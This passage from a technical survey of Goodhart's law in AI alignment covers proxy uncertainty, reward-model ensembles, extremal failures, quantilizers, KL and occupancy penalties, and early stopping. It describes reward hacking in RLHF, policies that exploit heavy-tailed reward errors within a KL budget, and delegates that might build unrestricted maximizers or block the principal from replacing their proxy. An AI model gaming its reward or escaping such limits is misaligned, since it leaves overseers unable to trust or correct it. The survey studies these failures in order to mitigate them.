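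Demski concludes that, in the worst case, a true goal with less than half of the weight gets no consideration. Suppose each candidate goal gives outcomes a value from 0 to 1, the true goal has weight w, and the agent picks the plan with the highest weighted average. A plan worth 1 to the true goal and 0 to the others averages w, while a plan worth 0 to the true goal and 1 to the others averages 1 − w. If w is below one half, the agent picks the second plan. Demski expects real cases to be better, because goals that fit the same human behaviour should overlap.

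Armstrong replied in the comments that this worst case assumes a true goal that is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable would greatly reduce the true goal, the agent will avoid losing it even when that goal has a low weight. If the rival plan gave the true goal −100 instead of 0, for example, a weight of 0.1 would lower that plan's average by 10 points, far more than the other goals could add. This is a good reply if the principal knows where the steep losses are, and Armstrong himself says that such information has to be included. Demski preferred not to rely on assumptions about resources.

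Without such losses, uncertainty gives the agent little reason to compromise. In the comments, Demski described an agent that gives a 50% chance each to a goal of making paperclips and a goal of making staples. If objects that serve as both are inefficient to make, it will fill the universe with one or the other. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, discusses a similar case, in which a gambler doesn't know which slot machine pays and never sees the winnings. The gambler maximizes expected value by playing the machine most likely to pay. Demski mentions the alternative of multiplying the candidate goals together, each raised to the power of its weight, so that a plan scoring zero on any goal would score zero overall. He expects this rule to have its own problems.

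An agent that uses Bayesian estimates should not expect to be disappointed, according to its own prior. Demski asks for calibration as well, which means that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them once the results are in. If options with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to average 0.5, a calibrated learner lowers its estimates for them and starts to prefer options at around 0.989. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all wrong may never make this correction. Calibration deals with much of the regressional effect because it helps where results are plentiful, but it cannot help with scores the learner has rarely or never encountered.

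**Is the true goal among the candidates?** Armstrong agreed that realizability is needed. He proposed defining the goal as whatever a specified process constructs from human preferences, which puts it among the candidates by definition. Demski doubted that humans exactly have a utility function, and thought methods that don't assume one would be more robust. Armstrong's definition moves the risk to the process, which could construct something people don't want.

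Armstrong returned to the question from the other side, asking how little a delegate needs to know. Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, starts with an agent that knows M and considers any error X exactly as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel, and the agent simply maximizes M. Then he adds one fact: maximizing M does worse on G than some default policy would. Since G = M − X, this means that

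E[X | maximize M] − E[X | default] > E[M | maximize M] − E[M | default].

Moving from the default to the maximum must increase the error more than the proxy. This rules out more than half of the possible errors, so the agent no longer maximizes M blindly. A more powerful agent can raise M further, so it can learn more about X from the same fact.

A commenter objected that the inequality concerns only two policies. Unless X has some known structure, the agent can look for another policy whose M is almost as high and which the inequality doesn't cover. Armstrong conceded the point: "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information."

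Another commenter showed that even considerably more information may not be enough. Let G = x + 2y and M = x, where x and y draw on a shared pool, so x + y cannot exceed 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, raising x to 10 increases G from 22 to 30, but raising x to 20 forces y down to 0 and reduces G to 20. An agent might know that M leaves out exactly one variable, that G is a weighted sum and that the pool is limited to 20. It still couldn't tell whether to stop at x = 10, because if the weight on y were one half instead of two, it would be right to continue to 20.

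By 2021 the disagreement had narrowed. Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, accepts that a Goodhart problem always remains if the utility function leaves out key variables. If an AI's target includes only world GDP and human survival, no way of combining the two will make it value happiness. Putting a variable in the wrong category, such as treating something essential as merely nice to have, does similar damage. Misjudging how many variables matter is usually less serious.

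Armstrong still prefers a Bayesian mixture to the more cautious rule of maximizing the minimum across candidate goals. That rule can sacrifice almost any amount of value to guard against a remote possibility. He says a good argument for caution in a particular case can be added to the mixture as a further consideration with a value assigned to it. This works only for arguments the principal has thought of, but caution is also meant to protect against considerations nobody has thought of, which can't be assigned a value in advance.

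### Inverse reward design and ensembles

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in a 2017 paper of that name, derives this kind of uncertainty from the proxy itself. The delegate treats M as evidence about G instead of as an instruction. It assumes the principal chose M because M led to good behaviour in the environments the principal had in mind, so it considers a candidate goal more plausible the higher that goal rates the behaviour. The delegate then has reason to trust M in those environments and to doubt it elsewhere.

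In their example, the principal designs a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. The reward gives no evidence about whether lava is harmless or disastrous. Uncertainty alone would not keep the robot away from lava, because good and bad values would cancel if they were equally likely, as Armstrong's symmetric errors do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also make the robot averse to risk. The robot must also recognize lava as new, which is a smaller version of the realizability problem.

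For language models, developers can approximate Bayesian estimation with less computation by using an ensemble. They train several reward models (networks that predict which answers people would prefer) and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The delegate can then maximize the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Coste and colleagues tested both rules on small language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), with a larger reward model standing in for G. Both rules greatly reduced the damage from optimizing too hard.

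Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion the same year, in *Helping or Herding?* Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members made the same mistake on some answers.

A simple model shows why adding members doesn't solve this. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with variance s and an independent part with variance t. The average of k members then has an error variance of s + t/k. Adding members shrinks t/k towards zero but leaves s unchanged. Disagreement among members reveals only the independent part, so a delegate that avoids disagreement can still select heavily for the shared error.

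## Extremal Goodhart: reaching states where the proxy was never checked

A principal who audited enough ordinary options could have found any of the errors discussed so far, even the rare ones. But a delegate with better tools can also create states that did not exist when anyone compared M with G. In Garrabrant's example, humans evolved to like sugar when it was scarce and sweetness was a fair guide to nutrition. They later learned to produce as much sugar as they wanted, and the same preference began to harm their health.

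### Two ways for the relationship to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two kinds. In model insufficiency, one relationship between M and G holds everywhere, but the principal knows only an approximation to it, either from having too few observations or from preferring a simpler measure. Their formula is

M(s) = G(s) + G′(s),

where G′ is the error that the simplification leaves behind. It plays the same part as X, but it is a fixed function of the state instead of random noise.

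Suppose that setting a dial to t has the value G = t − 0.01t³, and that a principal who has only seen settings between 0 and 1 adopts the proxy M = t. At t = 1 the proxy is off by about 1%, which ordinary measurement noise could hide. G peaks at about 3.85 when t is about 5.8, then falls to 0 at t = 10 and −60 at t = 20. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same mistake in machine learning, where a system may fit a simple curve because the more complicated terms are small in the region it has data on. Selection then moves towards regions where those terms matter.

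In a change of regime, the principal may have learned the relationship correctly for the observed range, but a different one holds beyond some boundary a:

G = M + p if M ≤ a, and G = M + q if M > a.

If p and q are constants and q is smaller, the failure is mild. With a = 10, p = 0 and q = −3, G drops from 10 to 7 at the boundary and then rises again, so a delegate that can push M beyond 13 more than recovers the loss. Real boundaries can be worse, because beyond them G may fall as M rises or be unrelated to M.

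Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples involving wind speed. In the first, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, which changes the relationship between measured wind speed and storm damage. In the second, the change is in the atmosphere itself. Wind speed depends on height in one way inside the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, and in another way above it. Someone who has correctly learned the relationship inside the layer and uses height as a proxy for wind speed will misjudge the wind speed once they go above the layer.

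More precise measurements over the range already sampled could reveal only one of the two kinds. In the dial example, the cubic term is present between 0 and 1, even if it is small, so precise enough measurements there would reveal it. But measurements taken inside the boundary layer don't show what the wind does above it. A Bayesian correction would need a prior that already covered the unseen region.

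### When the edge of the possible decides the winner

Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example, in which M and G are correlated normal variables restricted to a large disc, M² + G² < R². A delegate samples points and takes the one with the highest M. The restriction hardly affects ordinary points, so at first a larger sample raises the chosen point's G as well. Once the sample is large enough, the chosen point lies near the edge of the disc, where M is almost R and G is almost 0.

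The reversal can occur far from most of the points. For example, suppose that before the cut, M and G each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and let R be 4. The cut then removes only about 0.3% of the points and leaves the correlation at roughly 0.8.

| Score M | Share of options that score at least this | Expected G inside the disc | Expected G without the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
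| 2 | 1 in 47 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2.9 | 1 in 1,200 | 2.08 | 2.32 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 200,000 | 1.67 | 2.80 |
| 3.8 | 1 in 70 million | 1.08 | 3.04 |
| 3.95 | 1 in 30 billion | 0.50 | 3.16 |

A principal who tried delegates that searched ten, a hundred and several hundred options would see G improve each time. But a delegate that searched 70 million would do worse than the one that searched a hundred.

Without the disc, the only error is regressional, and the last column never starts to fall. Garrabrant separates the two variants by noting that regressional error remains in the plain normal case while extremal error disappears.

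This case is extremal because the outcome comes to depend on a boundary that had almost no influence on ordinary options. At M = 3.95, no point in the disc has a G above 0.63, so the old correlation can no longer produce a high G. A reversal alone would not identify the extremal variant, since an error that depends on the goal can also make G fall as M rises.

### Paying for the proxy with everything else

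Boundaries like this one are common because good things compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition, and *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example of it small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose the principal cares about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and that the goal is G = x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is M = x. Neither quantity can go below 0, and resources limit the two together:

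2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32 and is worth 6.64. The world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6 and uses 16 of the 20 units available. Neth compares only the start and the end of the process. To follow the steps in between, we assume the delegate first uses up the spare resources and gives up beauty only when it has to.

| State (x, y) | M | G | Beauty lost per unit of extra happiness, at this point |
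|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 | none, while resources are spare |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 | no beauty left to give up |

A weak delegate that reaches (3.58, 3) does nearly as well as possible. A stronger one reaches (4, 2) and leaves the principal no better off than at the start. The strongest gives up the last two units of beauty to gain a quarter of a unit of happiness. All three follow the same instruction, and the stronger the delegate, the higher the M it achieves.

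Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this ending. In their model, the principal values several features of the world, each with a lowest possible level, and the proxy covers only some of them. Increasing any feature uses more of a limited resource. If the delegate's optimization settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the delegate could lower an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy covers, which would raise M further, so the state would not be final.

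Their own example is a content recommendation system. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and G is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. G is highest, at 20, when each amount is 5. Maximizing a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and, if amounts cannot be negative, none of the other two, so G is about 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, G first rises, then levels off and falls. It ends below its starting level whichever two features the proxy covers.

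### When is the ending a bad one?

Driving the omitted features to their minimum is not always harmful, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result "may not even be suboptimal." Suppose that x + y cannot exceed 5, that G = x + 2y and that M = y. At that limit, each added unit of y replaces one unit of x and contributes twice as much to G, so a delegate that maximizes y also maximizes G.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition that guarantees a bad outcome. They require that, for every level of G, the feasible states with G at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of G, optimization eventually takes G below that level as long as an omitted feature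 can fall far enough.

Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because whether the principal ends up worse off also depends on how far the omitted feature can fall. In the example of happiness and beauty, the condition holds, but a delegate that starts from (2, 2), worth 4, ends at (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. The principal is slightly better off because beauty could not go below 0. A NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) similarly summarizes the theorem as saying that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

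The condition is too strong because it excludes any goal with a worst possible value. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the order of the states, so the delegate ends in the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3). The condition fails because the value can no longer fall below 0, even though the harm to the principal is of the same kind.

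Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every state that maximizes G has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Combined with the theorem about omitted features, it implies that the state that maximizes M does not maximize G. This shows that the principal could have done better, but not that the delegate did harm.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Optimizing the proxy must then eventually leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. The start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. The start at (2, 2) does not, although both starts satisfy Minimal Balance.

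Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to show, since it states that losing the feature would be worse than the status quo. It is still useful because it turns a question about all possible states into one that a principal may be able to answer. Someone who cannot write down their goal may still be sure that no amount of happiness would make up for a world without beauty. They only need to rank states, without saying how much better one is than another.

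The answer can change with the delegate's abilities, because Actual Balance covers every possible state, and a more capable delegate may make more states possible. Suppose the delegate finds a way to raise the limit from 20 to 200. It still drives beauty to 0, but happiness rises to 7.64, so a principal who started from (3, 3) now gains 1.64. However, the best possible state is now worth 13.29, so the shortfall has grown from 2.40 to 5.65. If G were the product of x and y instead of their sum, a world without beauty would be worth 0 however large the limit became. Whether extra capability eventually makes up for an omission depends on whether more of one good thing can replace another.

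Neither Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nor Neth uses the word "extremal", so placing their results under this variant is an interpretation. The harm comes from how extreme the value of M is. Any state with x at its maximum of 4.25 has y at 0, so selecting a state that arose on its own would not have avoided the loss. For that reason, the failure is treated here as extremal rather than causal, even though the delegate acts on the world to raise M.

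### Changing the proxy on the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest two remedies within their model. If the delegate could hold every feature the proxy omits at its present level, a suitable proxy would rise only when G did. They admit that this is hard to arrange when the set of omitted features is large and unknown. Alternatively, the principal could replace the proxy at regular intervals.

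Replacing the proxy does not help against an arbitrary delegate, which might sacrifice an enormous amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in M before the principal could react. The only safe instruction would be to switch the delegate off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the delegate wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from the omitted features goes into the measured ones. The principal then builds the proxy from the features that currently add the most value per unit of resources, and chooses again when the ranking changes.

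In the example of happiness and beauty, the principal should switch proxies before the spare resources run out, because once x exceeds y, another unit of beauty takes fewer resources than another unit of happiness and adds just as much value. A principal who waited until (3.58, 3) could still make beauty the proxy. The delegate would then give up some happiness for more beauty, and if the principal stopped it when the two were equal, it would reach the best state, which has a value of 6.64.

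This works only if the delegate changes the world slowly enough for the principal to respond and doesn't interfere with the principal's ability to replace the proxy. Both conditions are more doubtful when the delegate is more capable. Neth also objects that the principal has to know how much every feature contributes to G in the current state, which amounts to measuring G. A principal who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth's fallback, "chill optimization", is to stop whenever things get worse. This requires less knowledge, but the principal still has to notice that things are getting worse.

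### Why tests with weak delegates give no warning

Demski and Garrabrant find extremal failure especially worrying because an optimizer can behave very differently once it is strong enough, "often with little or no warning." They relate it to the difference between interpolating between known cases and extrapolating beyond them. With weak optimization, the principal may never see the proxy break down.

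The examples above differ in how much a careful tester could have seen. The dial's proxy is off by 1% at the edge of the observed range, which is a small clue. In the disc, the expected G at M = 2.5 is 1.96 instead of the 2.00 that the correlation predicts. Neth's example gives the tester no clue, because G rises by exactly as much as M between x = 3 and x = 3.58, and plotting one against the other gives a straight line. The line turns down where the spare resources run out, and no analysis of the earlier points could locate that turn. A principal who knew that happiness and beauty share a limited budget could have predicted it without running any tests.

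Weak delegates may also pass a test because they cannot do much. Marklund and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It would probably fall over and stay down, whatever its reward function. A far more capable robot that maximized an arbitrary reward function would do everything it could to rearrange the world, and the result would probably be catastrophic. The first robot is harmless because it is incompetent, so its harmlessness is not evidence that its reward function is good.

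Marklund and colleagues add a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if the principal can convey only a little information about G, there is some proxy that, optimized to some limited degree, does better than acting without any information, provided the uninformed options are not all equally good. The theorem does not show how to find that proxy or how far to optimize it. They think repairing the proxy after each failure does not solve the problem either, because a designer can usually rule out a particular failure once somebody has identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

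The results of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Neth don't locate the danger point either, because they describe only where a delegate ends up if it keeps raising a fixed proxy as far as it can, not how fast it gets there or how G changes on the way. A delegate that stops early may do only good, and one that lacks full control over the world may never push an omitted feature to its minimum. In Neth's model the optimizer causes every change, so there are no rivals or natural disasters. Neth accepts that the results concern only the long run, but thinks it foolish to hope that we will all be dead before such failures appear.

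If delegates grew stronger in small steps, and the principal could measure G after each one, the principal would lose little G in discovering the turn. A delegate that went slightly past it, to x = 3.7, would leave G at 6.51, only 0.07 below its value at the turn. The danger is much greater when the next delegate is much stronger than the last one tested and goes straight from 3.5 to 4.25. Small steps also help only if the principal can see what is being lost. In this example that is beauty, which was left out of the proxy because it was hard to measure. A principal who watched only the measured quantity would see steady improvement all the way to (4.25, 0).

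## Mild optimization: limiting how hard the proxy is pushed

A principal who can't tell where the proxy fails can still limit how hard the delegate optimizes it. Mild optimization covers designs that pursue a proxy only to a limited degree. They leave M unchanged and keep the delegate's choices close to ordinary ones, assuming that ordinary actions rarely go badly wrong.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2016. The principal supplies a fraction f and a trusted distribution P over actions, such as a record of what competent people do in the same situation. The delegate then takes three steps:

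1. It ranks the actions in P by their proxy value M.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions until they account for a share f of the probability in P, counting only part of the last action if necessary.
3. It picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities in P.

With f = 1, the delegate imitates P. As f approaches 0, it comes closer to maximizing M over the actions P contains. With f = 0.1, it could approximate the procedure by drawing 100 actions from P and choosing at random among the ten with the highest M.

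No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was in P, and the guarantee follows from this. Let an action's overestimate be M − G where M is too high, and 0 elsewhere, and let c be the average overestimate under P. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, then

expected overestimate = Σ Q(a) × overestimate(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/f) × overestimate(a) = c/f.

The two sides are equal in the worst case, when all of the overestimation lies in the top fraction f. MIRI solves the formula for f and concludes that a principal who can accept an expected overestimate of R should set f = c/R.

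The average c must leave out underestimates. If half of the actions had an error of +10 and half had an error of −10, the errors would average 0, yet the top half by M might consist entirely of actions with an error of +10.

The principal doesn't need to know which actions have large errors. MIRI compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. The same reasoning applies to any other kind of harm. If one action in a million from P would cause a disaster, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 choices. The bound also holds for heavy-tailed errors, provided their average is finite.

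### Three possible answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes a language model that can give three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Probability in the base model | Proxy M | True value G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

M weights the true value at 0.6 and an irrelevant feature, which is strongest in C, at 0.4. It still looks like a good proxy because its correlation with G across the base model's answers is 0.88. Gans uses the example to show what can happen when developers train a model against M. He doesn't discuss quantilizers, so the figures below are newly calculated from his numbers, with the base model as the trusted distribution.

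At f = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps all of C, which has probability 0.02, and fills the remaining 0.48 with A. Its expected G is (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.9)/0.5 = 0.88.

| Fraction kept (f) | Share of answers that are C | Expected M | Expected G | Bound on the overestimate (c/f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 | 0.048 |
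| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 | 0.240 |

Moderate selection helps because it removes B. Once B is gone, a smaller f only replaces A with C, and below about f = 0.064 the principal would do better with no selection. C is the only answer that M overestimates, so the expected overestimate equals the bound in every row.

The bound can also help the principal choose f. Expected G is at least expected M minus c/f, and a principal who knows c can calculate this floor without knowing the true value of any answer. Here the floor is highest at f = 0.51, where the delegate keeps all of A and C and none of B. Expected G is also highest there, although the two maxima need not coincide in general.

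### What a stronger delegate can still do

The guarantee doesn't depend on the delegate's ability. If f restricts the delegate to the top thousandth of P, being able to search a million options doesn't help it. In the earlier model, where G and X are independent and normal with equal variance, a quantilizer with f = 0.001 has an expected G of 2.38, close to the 2.29 from picking the best of 1,000 options. Picking the best of a million would give 3.44, so the limit wastes much of the stronger delegate's advantage when the errors are harmless.

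The limit helps when the errors are harmful. In the version of the model where one option in 100,000 has an extra 50 points of error, the expected G from searching a million options drops to about 1.1. The quantilizer's expected G drops only to 2.36, because the flawed options make up 1% of its choices.

A capable delegate can still use its knowledge to rank the actions. If P describes what doctors prescribe, a delegate that predicts the effects of drugs better than doctors do can pick out the prescriptions that will work best. But it can hardly ever use a treatment that no doctor would think of. With f = 0.01, the probability of an action that is one in a billion under P can rise to at most one in ten million. The limit applies equally to unheard-of cures and unheard-of disasters, which is a serious drawback for a principal who wanted new ideas from the delegate.

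### Where P, c and f come from

MIRI asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate c. Records of human behaviour are an obvious source, but they have to cover the kind of situation the delegate faces. If the principal trains a model to imitate people, the model will do so imperfectly. It may give a small probability to actions no person would take, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by 1/f.

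A quantilizer reduces what the principal must know about the error to a single number, the average c, but rare actions can largely determine c. An action with a probability of one in 100,000 and an error of a million adds 10 to c, and an audit would probably miss it, like the earlier flaw.

Ordinary noise makes the bound on the expected overestimate very loose. In the model with the rare flaw, c is about 0.4, almost all of it from normal errors. At f = 0.001, the bound is therefore about 400, while the true figure is about 2.9. The bound allows for all the noise to lie in the top thousandth of options, but noise affects options everywhere. If the principal counts only the flaw, c falls to 0.0005 and the bound to 0.5, which is accurate. The guarantee is most useful against rare, large errors, and the principal can leave ordinary noise to the Bayesian correction.

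Even a principal who has chosen f well will be tempted to lower it. MIRI calls the risk level "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance" until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the example with three answers, lowering f from 0.5 to 0.02 raises M by 3% and cuts G by more than half, but a principal who watches only M sees an improvement at every step. Past success is weak evidence that a lower f is safe, because only one answer in 25 was C at f = 0.5.

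### Many decisions and new agents

The bound c/f applies to one choice, but a delegate usually makes many. If the overestimates add up, their expected total over n choices is at most nc/f, so f must be at least nc/R to keep that bound within R. With c = 0.0001 and R = 1, one choice allows f = 0.0001. A thousand choices require f = 0.1, and 10,000 require f = 1, which leaves no room for optimization.

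Harm that builds up over several steps can be much worse. If a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and each has probability 1/10 under P, all ten occur together once in ten billion runs. But a quantilizer that chooses step by step with f = 0.1 takes all ten every time if each has the highest M of the steps available. For a sequence of n choices, the factor 1/f becomes (1/f)ⁿ.

The delegate could instead quantilize over complete ten-step plans, which would limit the disaster to one run in a billion at f = 0.1. It would also optimize far less, since it would choose once from the best tenth of plans instead of choosing every step from the best tenth. The principal would have to decide how long a plan is, and a delegate that works for years may never reach a natural end point.

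The limit may also disappear when the delegate improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI notes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization in either case. An unlimited maximizer would be better at raising M, so a plan to build one would rank highly.

The original bound covers that plan if c counts everything the new agent would go on to do. The plan is at most 1/f times as likely as under P. But this is reassuring only if building such an agent is rare under P. People do build strong optimizers and give them proxies, so a faithful record of human behaviour may contain many such plans. The principal would have to recognize these plans to remove them from P.

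### Penalties for moving away from the base model

Developers who train language models often use a softer limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model, then adjust the language model to score well on it. To keep the result close to the base model, they subtract a penalty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

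(probability in the base model) × exp(M/λ).

A smaller λ means stronger optimization. For the three answers A, B and C, expected G is 0.82 at λ = 0.1, peaks at about 0.86 near λ = 0.035, and falls to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005. Gans shows that expected G approaches 0.4 as λ goes to 0, because the model then almost always answers C. He recommends a larger λ when the reward may be wrong. He also suggests leaving the base model unchanged and selecting among its answers at the time of use, so the principal can change the selection without retraining.

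A quantilizer limits the factor by which any single answer's probability can grow, but a KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of that factor. A policy (a rule for choosing answers or actions) can therefore make a few answers vastly more likely and incur only a small penalty, as long as it seldom gives them. The table illustrates this for an error with a power-law tail, which exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5) under the base model. The policy behaves like the base model except that it occasionally gives an answer with an error above t, just often enough to raise average M by at least about 100.

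| Error exceeds (t) | How often the policy gives such an answer | How many times likelier than before | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 million | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 billion | 0.0024 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in a million | 100 trillion | 0.00003 |

The more extreme the answers are, the less KL divergence the policy needs for the same gain in M. A quantilizer with f = 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.69, which is higher than that of any of these policies, but it can at most double the probability of an answer.

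*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this in general. If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The proof uses the construction in the table and doesn't assume that X and G are independent. Another theorem extends the result to language models, which write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and get a reward only for the finished text. If the proxy's heavy tail comes from the error and G is light-tailed, average M can grow without limit while average G ends up no higher than the base model's.

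The penalty works when the tails are light. A policy with a small KL divergence can then gain only a little M. If G and X are also independent and G has no upper limit, expected G grows without limit as the developers weaken the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, a small one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 answers from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random text and for Starling on Llama's answers. Starling's rewards for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

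They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly, because random samples rarely reach the extremes. A policy that used the best sequence from this search 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. With the same divergence, a quantilizer could sample from the top 1/630,000 (approximately) of Llama's answers. At least for this search, rare extreme outputs were a poor way to raise M.

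These results come from two reward models, and the tests measured the tail of M, not the tail of X. Kwa and colleagues think light-tailed rewards strongly suggest light-tailed errors, but they doubt that the errors are independent of G. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Even under heavy-tailed error, training might never find the policies in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues consider them one family among many that score well. They worry more about what happens when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. Once average M is very large, a model can raise its score further by giving up some quality in its ordinary answers and using the freed KL allowance to make its rare extreme answers more extreme. A reward with a fixed upper limit would prevent this, because no single answer could contribute an enormous score.

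### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

A penalty on actions can also miss large changes in their results. For example, a slight turn of a steering wheel may put a car in another lane. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which compares how often the new policy and a reference policy that the principal trusts visit each combination of state and action. ORPO penalizes the square root of the chi-squared divergence (χ²) between these frequencies. χ² is the average of (r − 1)² over the reference policy's visits, where r is the new policy's frequency divided by the reference policy's.

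Squaring the ratio penalizes rare extremes heavily. For the three policies in the table above, √χ² rises from about 1,000 to 3,200 and then 10,000, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Comparing occupancies instead of actions would not be enough by itself, because *Catastrophic Goodhart* finds the same weakness in a KL penalty on occupancies.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, strengthen the method. They assume the principal knows the correlation ρ between M and G under the reference policy, and they look for the policy that does best under the worst G with that correlation. To see how much such a G could lose, measure M and G in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Then

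G = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z has standard deviation 1 and no correlation with M. If the new policy has an average M of m, it can lower the average of Z by at most √(χ² − m²). Its gain in G over the reference policy is therefore at least

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²).

For example, a policy with m = 2 and χ² = 9 is sure to gain about 0.8 standard deviations of G if ρ is 0.9. If ρ is only 0.4, the same policy could lose more than 1.2. ORPO's penalty leaves out the m², so it penalizes the policy even for the part of the change that M already accounts for.

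In the example with three answers, where ρ is 0.88, this floor for the quantilizers is 0.875 at f = 0.5, 0.80 at f = 0.1 and 0.40 at f = 0.02, almost exactly the true values. A principal who knew the correlation and the average and spread of G could use the floor to decide where to stop. The floor is this accurate because three answers leave Z very little freedom. With more options, it would usually be much lower than the true value.

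Liu and colleagues tested their method in five simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a small game about watering tomatoes, and RLHF. In the pandemic setting, M left out the political cost of restrictions, which G included. In the RLHF setting, M came from a language model with 70 million parameters and G from one with 8 billion. They ran five random seeds for each setting. Their method had better worst-case results than ORPO and was competitive with it on G. The worst-case advantage is partly by design, because their method optimizes worst-case performance.

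They attribute the original ORPO's failures to an undertrained network. Both methods train such a network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, which lets them estimate the ratio of visiting frequencies. In the original ORPO, the delegate still visited some states that the reference policy never did. Training the network more made ORPO more robust without any change to its objective. A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour thus depends on recognizing it, and examples are scarcest where the reference policy rarely goes. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does, because G could be arbitrarily bad outside that range.

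The principal also has to choose ρ. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they say there is currently no principled way to choose ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues chose theirs by looking at G, which a principal who needs a proxy cannot do.

### Stopping before the turn

The principal can also let the delegate optimize freely at first and stop it in time. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This makes every policy a point in a space with flat boundaries, where M and G each increase at a constant rate in a fixed direction. The principal doesn't know G's direction but knows that the angle between it and M's direction is at most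 θ.

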